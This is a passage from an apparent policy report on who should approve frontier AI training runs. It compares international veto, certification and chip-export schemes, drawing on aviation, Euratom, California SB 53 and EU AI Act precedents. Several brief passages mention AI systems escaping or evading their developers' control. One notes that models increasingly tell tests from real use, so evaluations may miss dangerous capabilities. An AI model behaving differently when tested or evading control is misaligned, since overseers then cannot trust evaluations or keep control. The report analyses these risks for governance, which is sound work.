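Supporters of the narrow view again reply that each state can control what happens on its own territory. Mia Mottley, prime minister of Barbados, wants that kind of control. Berliner Zeitung reports that she thinks her government should be able to switch off any AI system it buys and that this right should be a condition of purchase. She also wants a laboratory to pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados.

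A small state would struggle to enforce either demand. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, and a company that disliked its terms could stop selling there. The Advisory Body accepted that leading AI companies often have more direct influence over how people use their models than most countries do acting alone. Gill, citing the *World Development Report 2026*, said high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. The legal power to forbid AI-assisted attacks does little for a government that cannot detect them.

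Dependence on foreign models also makes it harder to assign responsibility. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, imagines a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from an American developer. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, local courts probably have jurisdiction over the company that deployed it, but the developer's liability is unsettled.

So the reply fails for many small states. But a wider list of criteria would not give them a say unless they also had votes. In MIRI's draft treaty, the Executive Council would start with the United States and China. Adding jobs and rights to its criteria would let those two governments decide what was good for countries such as Barbados.

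Even with a vote, a small state could only refuse models, and it may need access to them more than the power to refuse them. When US export controls led Anthropic to switch off two models in June, an international veto could not have restored them.

Small states might do better by setting terms together. French president Emmanuel Macron argued at the Barbados summit that access to markets should be conditional on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, according to dpa-AFX. Aviation offers a precedent. The Advisory Body notes that states enforce international safety standards by restricting market access, so a plane from New York can land in Geneva without a new safety audit. A group of importing countries could require tests in their own languages before a model went on sale. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, says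 models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. The group could require these tests without any power over training, as long as it was large enough that developers wanted its business.

### Harm that accumulates without one large event

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. The decisive route is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence. The accumulative route is a buildup of smaller harms that weaken economic and political institutions until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

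Suppose that cloned voices make fraud so common that people stop trusting banks and officials. Automation shrinks tax revenue, and hospitals and power companies come to rely on one foreign model. A cyberattack then disables that model, and the state can no longer cope with a failure it could once have handled. A reviewer would not have seen any of the earlier harms as a catastrophe. Tran also counts gradual cultural, informational or environmental damage as potentially catastrophic.

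Some evidence suggests that smaller harms are becoming more common. The World Internet Conference study, using data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counts about 400 AI incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. More than 60% involved digital security and robustness, human rights and privacy, or transparency and accountability. But the OECD's monitor is based on news reports, so part of the increase may come from greater press attention, and it is impossible to tell from a count whether the incidents combine into something worse.

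Accumulating risk is a problem even for the narrow view that international review should cover only catastrophic risks, because the final result is a catastrophe. If each of 50 models added 0.2 percentage points to the chance of collapse, a reviewer who examined them one at a time might find every model acceptable, although together they would add 10 points.

By the same arithmetic, a veto over individual runs is the wrong tool for accumulative risk. Refusing one of the 50 runs would remove only 0.2 points, and the reviewer would have no principled reason to pick that one. Accepting accumulative risk as a ground for refusal would also widen a narrow mandate, because a reviewer allowed to count small contributions could refuse almost any run. Job losses, misleading advertising and offensive content, for example, might all weaken a society a little.

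Measures that act on the total fit the problem better. The annual limit on the growth of frontier capability that OpenAI suggested in 2023 would slow all leading developers at once. Someone would also have to watch for harms that build up across countries, since no single government sees all of them. The Advisory Body points to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries created in 2009 to monitor the financial system and warn of systemic risks, but which cannot close a bank. An international AI body could similarly study labor markets, disinformation and dependence on a few suppliers, but have the power to refuse training runs on far fewer grounds.

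### Rights outside the home state

A home state gains tax revenue, jobs and strategic advantage from a frontier developer, while much of the harm to people's rights may fall on foreigners who cannot vote there. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. He would have had to establish which country's courts and law applied before anyone considered the false statement.

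Review before training would not have helped him, because nobody could have predicted that falsehood. Tran looks instead at ways to pay victims afterwards, including shared compensation funds and strict liability, under which a company pays without proof that it was careless. These suit individual injuries better than a veto does, though Tran warns that weak insurance markets and courts could leave people in poorer countries without payment.

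Surveillance is a harder case for the narrow view. If a government uses a foreign model to track journalists, it can't be relied on to regulate that use, and the developer's home state may prefer to protect the sale. An international human rights criterion could give the journalists some protection that neither government would provide. But its value would depend on who applied it, because governments that spy on journalists would probably sit on the international body too.

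Governments also find it harder to agree on a wide mandate when it is binding. The Council of Europe's members already share a human rights court, but their AI convention lets each party either apply its main duties directly to private companies or address the risks from those companies by other measures. It leaves out national defense and does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect national security. In February 2026, 88 countries and international organizations endorsed a declaration covering subjects from workers' skills to energy efficiency, according to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems*. The declaration only takes note of a voluntary charter on sharing AI resources, and its planned platform for trusted AI tools is also voluntary. Governments accepted these broad subjects but kept the decisions for themselves,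 so the declaration is weak evidence that they would let an international body refuse a training run on the same grounds.

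## The case for leaving every criterion to the home state

Under the third view, the home state would judge everything from pathogens to advertising, and its approval would be enough. The international body would have no power over any training run. Some people who hold this view want no international review at all. Others want an international body to check whether each country has a competent regulator, and to leave the applications to that regulator.

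### No international review

President Trump took this position in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, saying that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, as quoted in Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*.

Trump rejected international regulation of AI, refusing to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", and compared people who warn of an AI catastrophe to those who warned about global warming (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). The day before, he had posted that the United States led China and that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" (Mint, *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*). He also said his government would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice (Xinhua,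 2026, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*).

Only the last of these reasons concerns who should do the reviewing. Growth and the race with China are arguments against delay by anyone, including an American regulator. If the danger were imaginary, no one would need to review it. The Department of Justice mostly enforces existing law after someone has broken it, and foreign governments have no say in which cases it brings. The administration doesn't oppose all control of AI, since it used export controls against Anthropic's models in June. Gulf News reported that American and Chinese officials were discussing a channel for raising concerns about AI at the time Trump spoke.

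Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, said in an interview on 7 July that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance (RIA Novosti, *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, 2026, in Russian). He thought the world of algorithms was so complex that it was almost impossible to cover what was happening in Russia, China and the United States, and he asked how anyone could put all of that in one bag and pretend to be governing it.

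Grossi's quoted words do not go as far as the headline, in which he opposes global control of AI. He was speaking about governance in general and did not discuss licensing training runs. He also called for a practical approach based on some common criteria, and for work with leading companies to secure minimum guarantees, much as the IAEA works with Russia's nuclear company Rosatom. National regulators license power reactors, not the IAEA. Common criteria applied by national authorities are close to what the second version of this view proposes.

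### Certifying the regulator

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states, not companies or AI projects. Its authors came from universities, policy institutes and Microsoft.

Under the plan, each state first sets up its own regulator, and the states agree on minimum standards for those regulators. For example, the standards could require every state to license three things: models trained with more than about 10^24 operations, the companies that train them, and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A company would describe its training method, data and hardware to the national regulator before it began training. Data centers could not rent computing power to an unlicensed company or project.

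The organization then audits each state to check whether it has written the standards into law and whether its regulator can reliably enforce them. The second test is modeled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, which assesses countries on 11 practical outcomes as well as on their laws.

Trade restrictions enforce the certificate. Participating states pass laws against importing goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and they can also refuse to sell those states advanced chips. In a stronger version, a state must adopt these restrictions to obtain its own certificate. Enforcing an international agreement is usually a burden that each government hopes another will take on, but under this requirement a government that stopped enforcing would put its own market access at risk. Trager and colleagues concede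 that if a very large market left, others might follow, and the arrangement could weaken or collapse.

Suppose a company in state A applies to start a frontier training run. The international organization never sees the application. Its auditors had already visited A's regulator and reviewed the law, the regulator's staff and its handling of past violations. If they had refused to certify A, the run could still go ahead, but companies in A would lose customers abroad and might have trouble buying chips. The penalty would fall on A's whole AI industry, including companies with good safety records.

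A state that cannot afford a technical regulator could ask the organization to monitor its companies, while keeping the power to punish them. The plan leaves out AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes. A government could therefore move a risky project into a defense program, where the certificate would not apply.

### Certification and the supply of chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes a system that uses chips as the main incentive. It starts with national rules that would tighten in stages. Companies would first notify their government of a planned frontier run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually perhaps need the regulator's approval. An International AI Agency would write common standards and check that states followed them.

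A Secure Chips Agreement would back up the agency. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield borrows this rule from Article III of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries without IAEA safeguards. He would phase it in, first by giving each advanced chip an identity number and recording its owner, then by auditing suppliers and adding security features to the chips. Members would withhold chips from states outside the system only at the end. A state that later met the standards could buy them again.

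The incentive could be strong because companies cannot avoid it by stockpiling chips, which become outdated within a few years. A developer that loses access to new chips soon falls behind. The supply chain is also unusually concentrated. Belfield thinks a registry could begin with reports from six companies, and the chips concerned make up less than 1% of high-end chips.

The agency Belfield proposes would be more intrusive than the one Trager and his co-authors describe. It would monitor companies and computing clusters as well as governments, and might eventually send inspectors to test whether a data center met the standards. Belfield places the two designs on a spectrum. As long as inspectors only report on compliance, the home state still decides each application. If a bad report automatically stopped a run, the agency would in effect have a veto.

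Belfield acknowledges the plan's main drawbacks: it would encourage smuggling and efforts to train models with less computation, it would divide countries into those that may buy the chips and those that may not, and it could antagonize China. He expects an agency made up of US allies to be more likely than one that includes China. An agency of allies would leave China outside both the standards and the inspections. US export controls already deny China the best chips, so the threat of losing them would give it little reason to comply, though an offer to restore access might persuade it if China believed the offer.

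### What states kept for themselves in 1944

Both plans draw on international institutions that oversee national regulators, and civil aviation is the clearest precedent. More than 50 governments met in Chicago in late 1944 to write rules for postwar aviation. Canada and Britain wanted an international authority to control matters such as routes, fares or the number of flights. Australia and New Zealand proposed international ownership of airlines on the main world routes. The United States, which expected its airlines to dominate, wanted them free to compete. The governments could not agree on an economic regulator, and they gave the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) mainly technical work. States settled who could fly where in bilateral deals, beginning with an influential agreement between Britain and the United States in 1946.

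The Chicago Convention also leaves individual safety decisions to states. Under Article 37, states work toward uniform standards, which ICAO adopts. The state where an airline registers its aircraft certifies that they are fit to fly, and under Article 33, other states must recognize the certificate if its requirements meet or exceed ICAO's minimum standards. A state that cannot comply with a standard may depart from it under Article 38 but must notify ICAO of the difference.

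ICAO later began to audit how well states supervise aviation, and since 1999 those audits have been mandatory. They examine laws, licensing systems and how states handle safety problems, but do not certify aircraft. ICAO publishes the results but cannot ban an airline. As Trager and colleagues describe, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that country's oversight below ICAO standards. China and the European Union have related policies.

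Part of this precedent supports the narrow view, because a two-key treaty could copy aviation's division by subject between technical safety and commercial questions. The home-state view relies on the further choice to keep ICAO out of individual safety decisions. Article 38 also makes the aviation system more lenient than either AI plan. An equivalent clause for AI would let a government announce that it did not apply the standard on loss of control, and other states would have to decide whether to punish it.

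Trager and his co-authors point out that airline accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better engines, radar and pilot training also contributed to the fall, and audits were mandatory only in the last two decades of that period. Their figures for the Financial Action Task Force are more direct evidence that audits can change national law. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, though this does not show that criminals launder less money.

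### What the home state gains

No foreign official would rule on a company's project. According to Trager and colleagues, governments would not need to grant the organization special powers by treaty, because the pressure to comply would come from national trade laws. However, a government is not fully free to choose its own laws if it loses chips or customers when auditors dislike them. An American president who objects to global control would probably also object to foreigners grading American regulators, though he might find a grade easier to ignore than a veto.

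The gain in secrecy is larger. Trager and his co-authors describe national regulators as a "firewall" between companies and the international organization. Suppose a developer finds a way to train models with a tenth of the computation. A national inspector could learn of it without a rival government finding out, while an international inspector might pass it on. They note that some states are believed to have learned nuclear secrets through the IAEA. Business Standard reports that the US government has already asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models even from Britain's testing institute until US authorities have reviewed them.

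The firewall cannot protect everything, because the people who write the standards need some of the protected information. They will set a computation threshold in the wrong place if they do not know how efficient the best training methods have become. The organization could handle this information as the IAEA handles intelligence, by letting few staff see it and penalizing leaks. It could also consider standards that a leading state recommends without explaining why, but other governments would then have to trust the state whose judgment they wanted someone to check.

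Home-state control also leaves room for experiment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, and an international rule is usually harder to repeal than a national one. For example, models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so tests can miss dangerous capabilities, and a treaty that fixed today's tests as its standard could soon give little assurance of safety. Under separate regulators, one country could rely on licences and another on independent audits, and each could copy what worked. Countries can learn this way about ordinary harms, but a failed experiment with a catastrophic risk might leave nobody able to learn from it.

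National decisions should also be faster, since an applicant would wait in one queue instead of two. Trager and his co-authors fear that quarrels over who governs the organization could leave it "sclerotic". But certification still requires negotiation. Belfield notes that the IAEA agreed its model terms for comprehensive inspections only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. In 2023 Trager and his co-authors wanted states to settle the structure of the proposed regime within six months of a summit, but states have since held several AI summits without creating it.

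### Risks that foreigners bear

Under either version, the home state alone judges risks that fall partly on people in other countries. Trager and colleagues recognize that competition can push governments to weaken their rules to help their own companies, and they intend minimum standards to prevent this. But regulators must still use judgment in applying the rules. Even with a good law and a capable staff, a regulator can accept a weak safety argument from a company that its government wants to succeed, and the auditors may not look at that file until the run is over, if at all.

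Aviation has had a failure of this kind. In 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and regulators elsewhere largely relied on its judgment. Faulty flight-control software contributed to crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, which killed 346 people, most of them not American. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, and dozens of countries followed. The FAA grounded it two days after China. Foreign governments could protect their passengers by closing their airports and airspace to the plane, but they did so only after the second crash.

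Closing a market would work less well against the worst AI risks. A country that refuses to buy a model is still exposed to a pathogen that someone designed with that model abroad, or to an AI system that escapes its developer's control. Trade restrictions can give the home state a reason to regulate properly before a training run, but they give the importing state little protection if the home state fails to do so.

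With the hypothetical error rates given at the start, audits would have to cut the home regulator's wrong approvals to a tenth to make up for the lack of a second reviewer. But a single reviewer would wrongly refuse fewer harmless runs, and audits that improved its judgment could reduce both kinds of mistake. That may make a single reviewer the better choice for ordinary risks, but it is harder to defend when one wrong approval could cause mass death.

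Certification would also have the least force against the United States, where it matters most. American companies run many of the largest training projects and design most of the chips, so the country has less to fear from a chip embargo than almost any other. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control parts of the chip supply chain that the United States could not quickly replace, but all four depend on the United States for much of their security. European or Asian governments could close their markets to American AI, but their own companies would lose tools they use. Auditors who found the American regulator inadequate would write their report knowing this.

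### The list returns in the minimum standards

A body that audits regulators must know what the regulators are supposed to check. Trager and his co-authors leave states to decide the types of risk at a summit. They concentrate on frontier models and threats to public safety, where they think governments share the most interests, but say the system could cover broader issues if states agreed. Their examples of harms it might reduce include algorithmic bias.

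The Chicago Convention shows how such a list can grow. Article 37 names subjects for standards, including air traffic control, the licensing of crews and the airworthiness of aircraft, and allows others concerned with the "safety, regularity, and efficiency of air navigation" when they seem appropriate. ICAO adopted standards on aircraft noise in 1971, on security against hijacking and sabotage in 1974 and on carbon dioxide emissions from aircraft in 2017. Its Council can adopt a standard by a two-thirds vote, so governments did not have to negotiate a new convention each time.

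An extra criterion would do different damage under two-key approval than under certification. With two-key approval, if a treaty let the international reviewer consider jobs, the reviewer could stop a particular run because of them. If the minimum standards for certification covered jobs, no foreign reviewer could stop the run, and each state could write its own labor law to meet the standard. But a state whose law fell short could lose chips and export markets for its whole AI industry. Governments with weak labor protection or unusual rules on speech would therefore have as much reason to fight over the minimum standards as over the grounds for refusal.

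## Can catastrophic and cross-border risk be defined tightly enough?

Criteria for either a veto or a certificate need wording that officials from different countries would apply in much the same way. A treaty on frontier AI would have to exclude whole subjects from international review and define how large or how likely a danger must be before the reviewer may act. Lawyers have managed to write such exclusions since the 1950s, but they have had more trouble defining the level of danger.

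Recent AI proposals have the same difficulty. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed agreements that researchers and campaigners had proposed since 2023. The review left out risks to the labor market, the environment and global equality because the proposals did not directly apply to them. But the training computation that would trigger regulation ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

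### A closed list in the IAEA Statute

The IAEA's founding treaty, the 1956 Statute, sets an early narrow mandate. Article XII.A.1 lets the agency examine a nuclear reactor's design and approve it "only from the view-point of" ensuring that the reactor will not further any military purpose, meets the applicable health and safety standards, and allows inspectors to apply safeguards. Safeguards are checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Article XII.A.5 similarly uses "solely" to limit the agency's approval of the chemical processing of used fuel.

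An official could not reject the reactor design because they thought it overpriced or unsuited to the country's needs. The drafters did use an open list for assistance. When a state asks the agency to help with a project, Article XI requires the Board of Governors to consider the project's usefulness, its funding, the fair distribution of resources and "such other matters as may be relevant". The board therefore has wide discretion over assistance, while the agency has little over designs. An AI treaty could copy this, with a closed list of grounds for refusing a training run and an open list of factors for sharing computing power or test results.

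Even the closed list can expand, because the agency itself adopts the safety standards, and Article III lets it include standards for labor conditions. In principle, a reactor could fail review because of the working conditions its operator planned for the staff. If an AI treaty let the international body refuse any run that broke "applicable safety standards", the grounds for refusal could grow as ICAO's standards have.

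The Statute is also limited evidence because its design clause covers only projects that the agency supports and arrangements in which the parties ask it to apply safeguards. If a state breaks the terms, the agency can suspend its help and take back material, but the clause gives it no power over a reactor that a state builds by itself. Governments therefore had less reason to fight over the word "only" than they would if it limited a veto over their leading AI companies.

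### A second key that depends on a border

In 1957 six Western European states adopted something closer to two-key approval in the treaty founding the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), through which they planned to develop nuclear power together. Article 34 requires a member state planning "particularly dangerous experiments" to take extra health and safety measures and to obtain the opinion of the European Commission, now the EU's executive, beforehand. The home state then decides alone unless the effects are "liable to affect the territories of other Member States", in which case the Commission must also give its assent.

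The clause does not define "particularly dangerous" or list the effects that count. Both gaps mattered in 1995.

On 13 June of that year France announced new nuclear tests at Mururoa, an atoll in French Polynesia. The nearest territory of another member state was Pitcairn Island, a British possession about 800 km away. France carried out the first test on 5 September. The next day the Commission's president, Jacques Santer, told the European Parliament that he could not yet say whether Article 34 applied. Commission officials visited the site later that month, but France kept them out of some facilities. A second test followed on 1 October. The Commission reached its decision on 23 October, 132 days after the announcement and four days before the third test. This chronology comes from the Court of First Instance's 1995 order in *Marie-Thérèse Danielsson, Pierre Largenteau and Edwin Haoa v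 Commission*, a case brought by three residents of Tahiti.

The Commission decided that Article 34 covered military as well as civil experiments. But it would treat an experiment as particularly dangerous only if there was a "perceptible risk of significant exposure" of workers or the public to ionizing radiation. It found no such risk at Mururoa, so it never had to decide whether to assent.

The Commission also argued in court that Article 34 did not cover environmental damage without radiological consequences, such as a landslide or tidal wave. The residents pointed out that in 1979 a device had jammed halfway down its shaft and caused a major underwater landslide when it exploded. They feared that another landslide could send a wave as far as Pitcairn. A wave that drowned people there would have been cross-border harm in any ordinary sense, but under the Commission's interpretation Article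 34 would not have covered it.

Opponents on both sides attacked this reading. Green MEP Nuala Ahern called the definition of a particularly dangerous experiment incorrect, according to a report in the archive European Sources Online. The French government told the court that the treaty's health and safety chapter did not apply to military activity. A British minister had already told Parliament the same about nuclear weapons tests, according to Hansard (1995). Within the Commission, Environment Commissioner Ritt Bjerregaard wanted legal action, while Santer said the Commission "must be convinced scientifically and technically" that France had broken the rules, according to European Sources Online. Much of the evidence had to come from France.

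In December the court's president dismissed the residents' request to suspend the decision. The tests affected them in the same way as everyone else in Polynesia, so they had no standing to sue. He did not decide whether Article 34 covered military tests.

The Commission may well have been right on the facts. An international study that the IAEA published in 1998 found radiation doses from the atolls too low to cause detectable health effects. But even with a narrow clause, a reviewer had to decide what "dangerous" meant while the activity was under way, using information that the home state controlled. An AI treaty could avoid part of this problem by forbidding a training run to start until the international body had answered, but it would still need to say which harms counted.

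### A tighter clause and a wide exclusion

Article 37 of the Euratom Treaty is more exact. Before a state disposes of radioactive waste, it must send the Commission enough data to determine whether the plan could contaminate the water, soil or airspace of another member state. The Commission has six months to deliver its opinion. In 1988 the European Court of Justice held that the state must send the data before its own authorities approve the disposal (UN Environment Programme summary, 1988). The Commission reviewed the article's use between 1994 and 2003 and found that several states had not followed it properly, but it judged that their disposal practices were unlikely to cause significant contamination (Nuclear Engineering International's *EU waste report*).

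Article 37 of the Euratom Treaty specifies a substance (radioactive waste), a route (water, soil or air) and a place (another member state), and engineers can measure the radiation in a river. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for measuring a model's ability to help make a weapon. The Commission's opinion under Article 37 is also only advisory, so a mistaken opinion does less harm than a wrongful veto would.

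The treaty's scope mattered more than its wording on risk. From 1962 to 1996 the British defence ministry ran a small research reactor called Jason at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich. The Commission sued when Britain did not send it data on the waste from dismantling the reactor. It argued that protecting the public from radiation had to extend to military sites. The court rejected that argument in April 2005. According to the summary from InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the judges reasoned that the treaty contained no exceptions for national defence, unlike the treaty founding the European Economic Community, which the same states signed on the same day. They concluded that the drafters had not meant it to cover military activity.

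France's position in 1995 was therefore correct. Article 34 had never covered nuclear weapons tests, the most dangerous experiments a member state was likely to carry out. Several AI texts contain similar exclusions, and no definition of catastrophic risk can bring an excluded activity within a text's scope.

### Counting deaths and damage in California

The California legislature chose numbers. Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, regulates developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following, as set out in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025),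 a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that people could readily find elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the law's focus with more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. The definition also excludes mass layoffs, because they are not a single incident and no item on the list describes them.

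California's definition is good at keeping subjects out, but it works less well as a test of what deserves an international veto because its thresholds are low. A $1.1 billion theft by an AI agent acting alone would qualify even if nobody was hurt, and so would 51 serious injuries in one California city. The definition also has no cross-border condition, which a state legislature had no reason to add. An earlier version of the bill required more than 100 deaths or injuries, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Legislators halved that figure, which shows that it was a political choice. In a treaty, many governments would have to agree on it.

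The law sets a threshold for the harm but not for its probability. Suppose one reviewer estimates a 1-in-1,000 chance that a model will help cause 10,000 deaths, or ten expected deaths, while another estimates a 1-in-100,000 chance, or 0.1 expected deaths. Both are considering a harm far above the limit of 50 deaths, but the definition does not specify how likely the harm must be for the risk to be "material", so they could reasonably reach different decisions on the same file.

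The list of conduct also does not clearly cover helping a person attack a power grid, which most supporters of a narrow mandate would want to include. It covers helping a person make a nerve agent, but its cyberattack item requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal directed each step with a model's help would probably fall outside the definition, however much damage it caused.

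Nobody has yet tested this wording in a dispute over whether a project may proceed, because the law requires safety frameworks and incident reports rather than permits. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers, but it does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

### Systemic risk in the European Union

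The European Union's AI Act uses a wider definition. Under Article 3(65), a "systemic risk" must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and able to spread at scale through the companies and products that rely on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of a model's reach or foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole".

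This definition does not set a number of victims or require a single incident. The Act's Recital 110, an explanatory passage, gives major accidents and disruption of critical sectors as examples, but also effects on democratic processes and economic security, and the spread of false or discriminatory content. When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission's list of large-scale harms included weapons, loss of control and cyber offence alongside harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

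The EU AI Act divides supervision mainly by what is being reviewed. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it exercises through its AI Office. *Recital 162* explains that this makes the best use of expertise at EU level. The AI Office may demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. National authorities supervise most AI systems, which are products and services that use a model, such as software for sorting job applications.

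Article 2(3) leaves national security to the member states and excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes from the Act. The EU institution that knows most about frontier models therefore has no authority over an intelligence agency's use of one, even if that use would endanger a neighboring country. This exclusion and California's exception for the federal government both repeat the gap that the Jason case exposed in Euratom.

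The division of supervision between the Commission and national authorities changed when the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments to the EU AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than two years after the Act itself. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments give the Commission's AI Office exclusive supervision of AI systems based on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and of AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. For example, the AI Office supervises a chatbot that OpenAI sells and builds on its own model, while a national authority normally supervises one that an unrelated retailer builds on the same model.

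Legislators kept some subjects under national control. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions for systems that fall under EU product legislation, certain high-risk systems, law enforcement, border management, some financial institutions and the courts. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office the power to carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for continuing breaches (National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)).

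Dividing work by object means officials don't have to decide whether a harm is catastrophic, but it would help little here. A training run produces a model, so a treaty that gave the international body authority over everything about models would include discrimination and political manipulation. The Omnibus also shows how quickly a dividing line can move when the same legislature can redraw it. EU governments accepted that within a union that has a common parliament and court. Governments in a new AI agency would have neither, and would probably want any change in the criteria to require their consent.

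### Sorting the criteria

A drafter could sort criteria by asking whether the harm crosses borders, whether it could be catastrophic, and whether a reviewer could judge it before training. The table applies these tests to the criteria listed at the start of the report, splitting jobs into two cases and adding energy use.

| Criterion | Does the harm cross borders? | Could it be catastrophic? | Can a reviewer judge it before training? |
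|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Only by forecast |
| Offensive cyber capability | Yes | Yes, if attacks reach essential services | Only by forecast |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Containment plans, yes; the model's behavior, only by forecast |
| Automated AI research | Indirectly, through later models | Indirectly, through later models | The developer's plans, yes; the capability, only by forecast |
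| Theft of model weights | Yes | Depends on the model | Security measures, yes |
| Chip and model exports | Yes | Rarely on their own | Yes |
| Staff clearance | Only through theft or sabotage | Rarely on its own | Yes |
| Mass unemployment | Often | Disputed | Hardly at all |
| Unfair dismissal | Rarely | No | No |
| Consumer protection and privacy | Often | Rarely | Training data, yes; later sales, no |
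| Permitted content | Often | Rarely | Hardly at all |
| Energy use | Yes, through emissions | Not from one run | Yes, fairly well |

The border test excludes very few harms. Tran counts a harm as cross-border when its impact, its scale or its chain of causes extends beyond one state. Companies usually build frontier models for sale in many countries, so misleading advertising and bad medical advice would both qualify. The International Law Commission's requirement of physical consequences is narrower, but it would exclude some cyberattacks. Most of the narrowing therefore has to come from the severity test.

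Help with biological weapons clearly meets the definition, since an engineered pathogen easily passes both the border test and the severity test. Unfair dismissal clearly does not. In 2026, for example, California's legislature considered proposals to stop employers from firing workers based solely on an AI system's decision. Such a firing happens in a particular workplace, a local court can hear the worker's claim, and another country can choose a different rule without endangering Californians. The same model could also lawfully advise a human manager, so banning its training would be a poor way to enforce the rule.

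The table also shows that the narrow view, which limits the criteria to catastrophic risks, leaves the international body with the questions that are hardest to answer in advance. Weapons assistance and loss of control are the strongest grounds for an international veto, but the reviewer would have to judge them before the model existed. Energy use, exports and staff clearance are relatively easy to judge from an application, but none of them is normally catastrophic in itself.

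Testing after training would only partly solve this. Scholefield and her co-authors cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which says evaluations cannot currently certify that a system is safe. They also describe the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model might answer difficult biology questions correctly and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti would like tests with unambiguous results, such as a randomized trial of whether non-experts could complete the relevant tasks with a model's help.

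The decision can then depend on who has the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil, whose proposals the same review covers, want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". An uncertain forecast would lead to refusal under that rule, but to approval if the body had to prove danger. Two treaties with identical definitions of catastrophic risk could produce very different decisions, so the burden of proof needs as much care as the definition.

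### Three hard cases

Automated AI research does no direct harm, but it can help build later models that are dangerous. SB 53's list does not include this capability, and a developer could reasonably say that no catastrophic incident had occurred or was foreseeable from this model alone. Waiting to act until a dangerous successor exists would defeat the purpose of review. To cover this risk, a treaty would have to name the capability and set a measurable limit, perhaps on how much research the system may do without human direction. Developers would resist, since this is one of the most valuable uses of a frontier model.

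Mass unemployment is difficult for a different reason. It could damage an entire national economy, so it might meet a definition based on national-scale harm, but it would build up over years through decisions by thousands of employers. Requiring that the harm come from a single incident would exclude it. That requirement would also exclude the gradual route to collapse that Kasirzadeh describes, as well as any slow loss of control that had no identifiable moment. Drafters could instead exclude employment effects by name, which would be less elegant but would keep those other risks covered.

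The harm from a training run's carbon emissions crosses every border, and a reviewer could estimate the emissions beforehand with reasonable confidence, but existing climate and energy rules are a better place to address them than international approval of models. A data center drawing 100 megawatts for 100 days would use 240,000 megawatt-hours. At 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, it would emit 96,000 tonnes, roughly 0.0003% of the world's annual emissions from fossil fuels. A steel mill with the same emissions would not need an international agency's permission. The AI Act calls for developers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption, which gives regulators the information without making it a reason to block a model.

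### One application under two definitions

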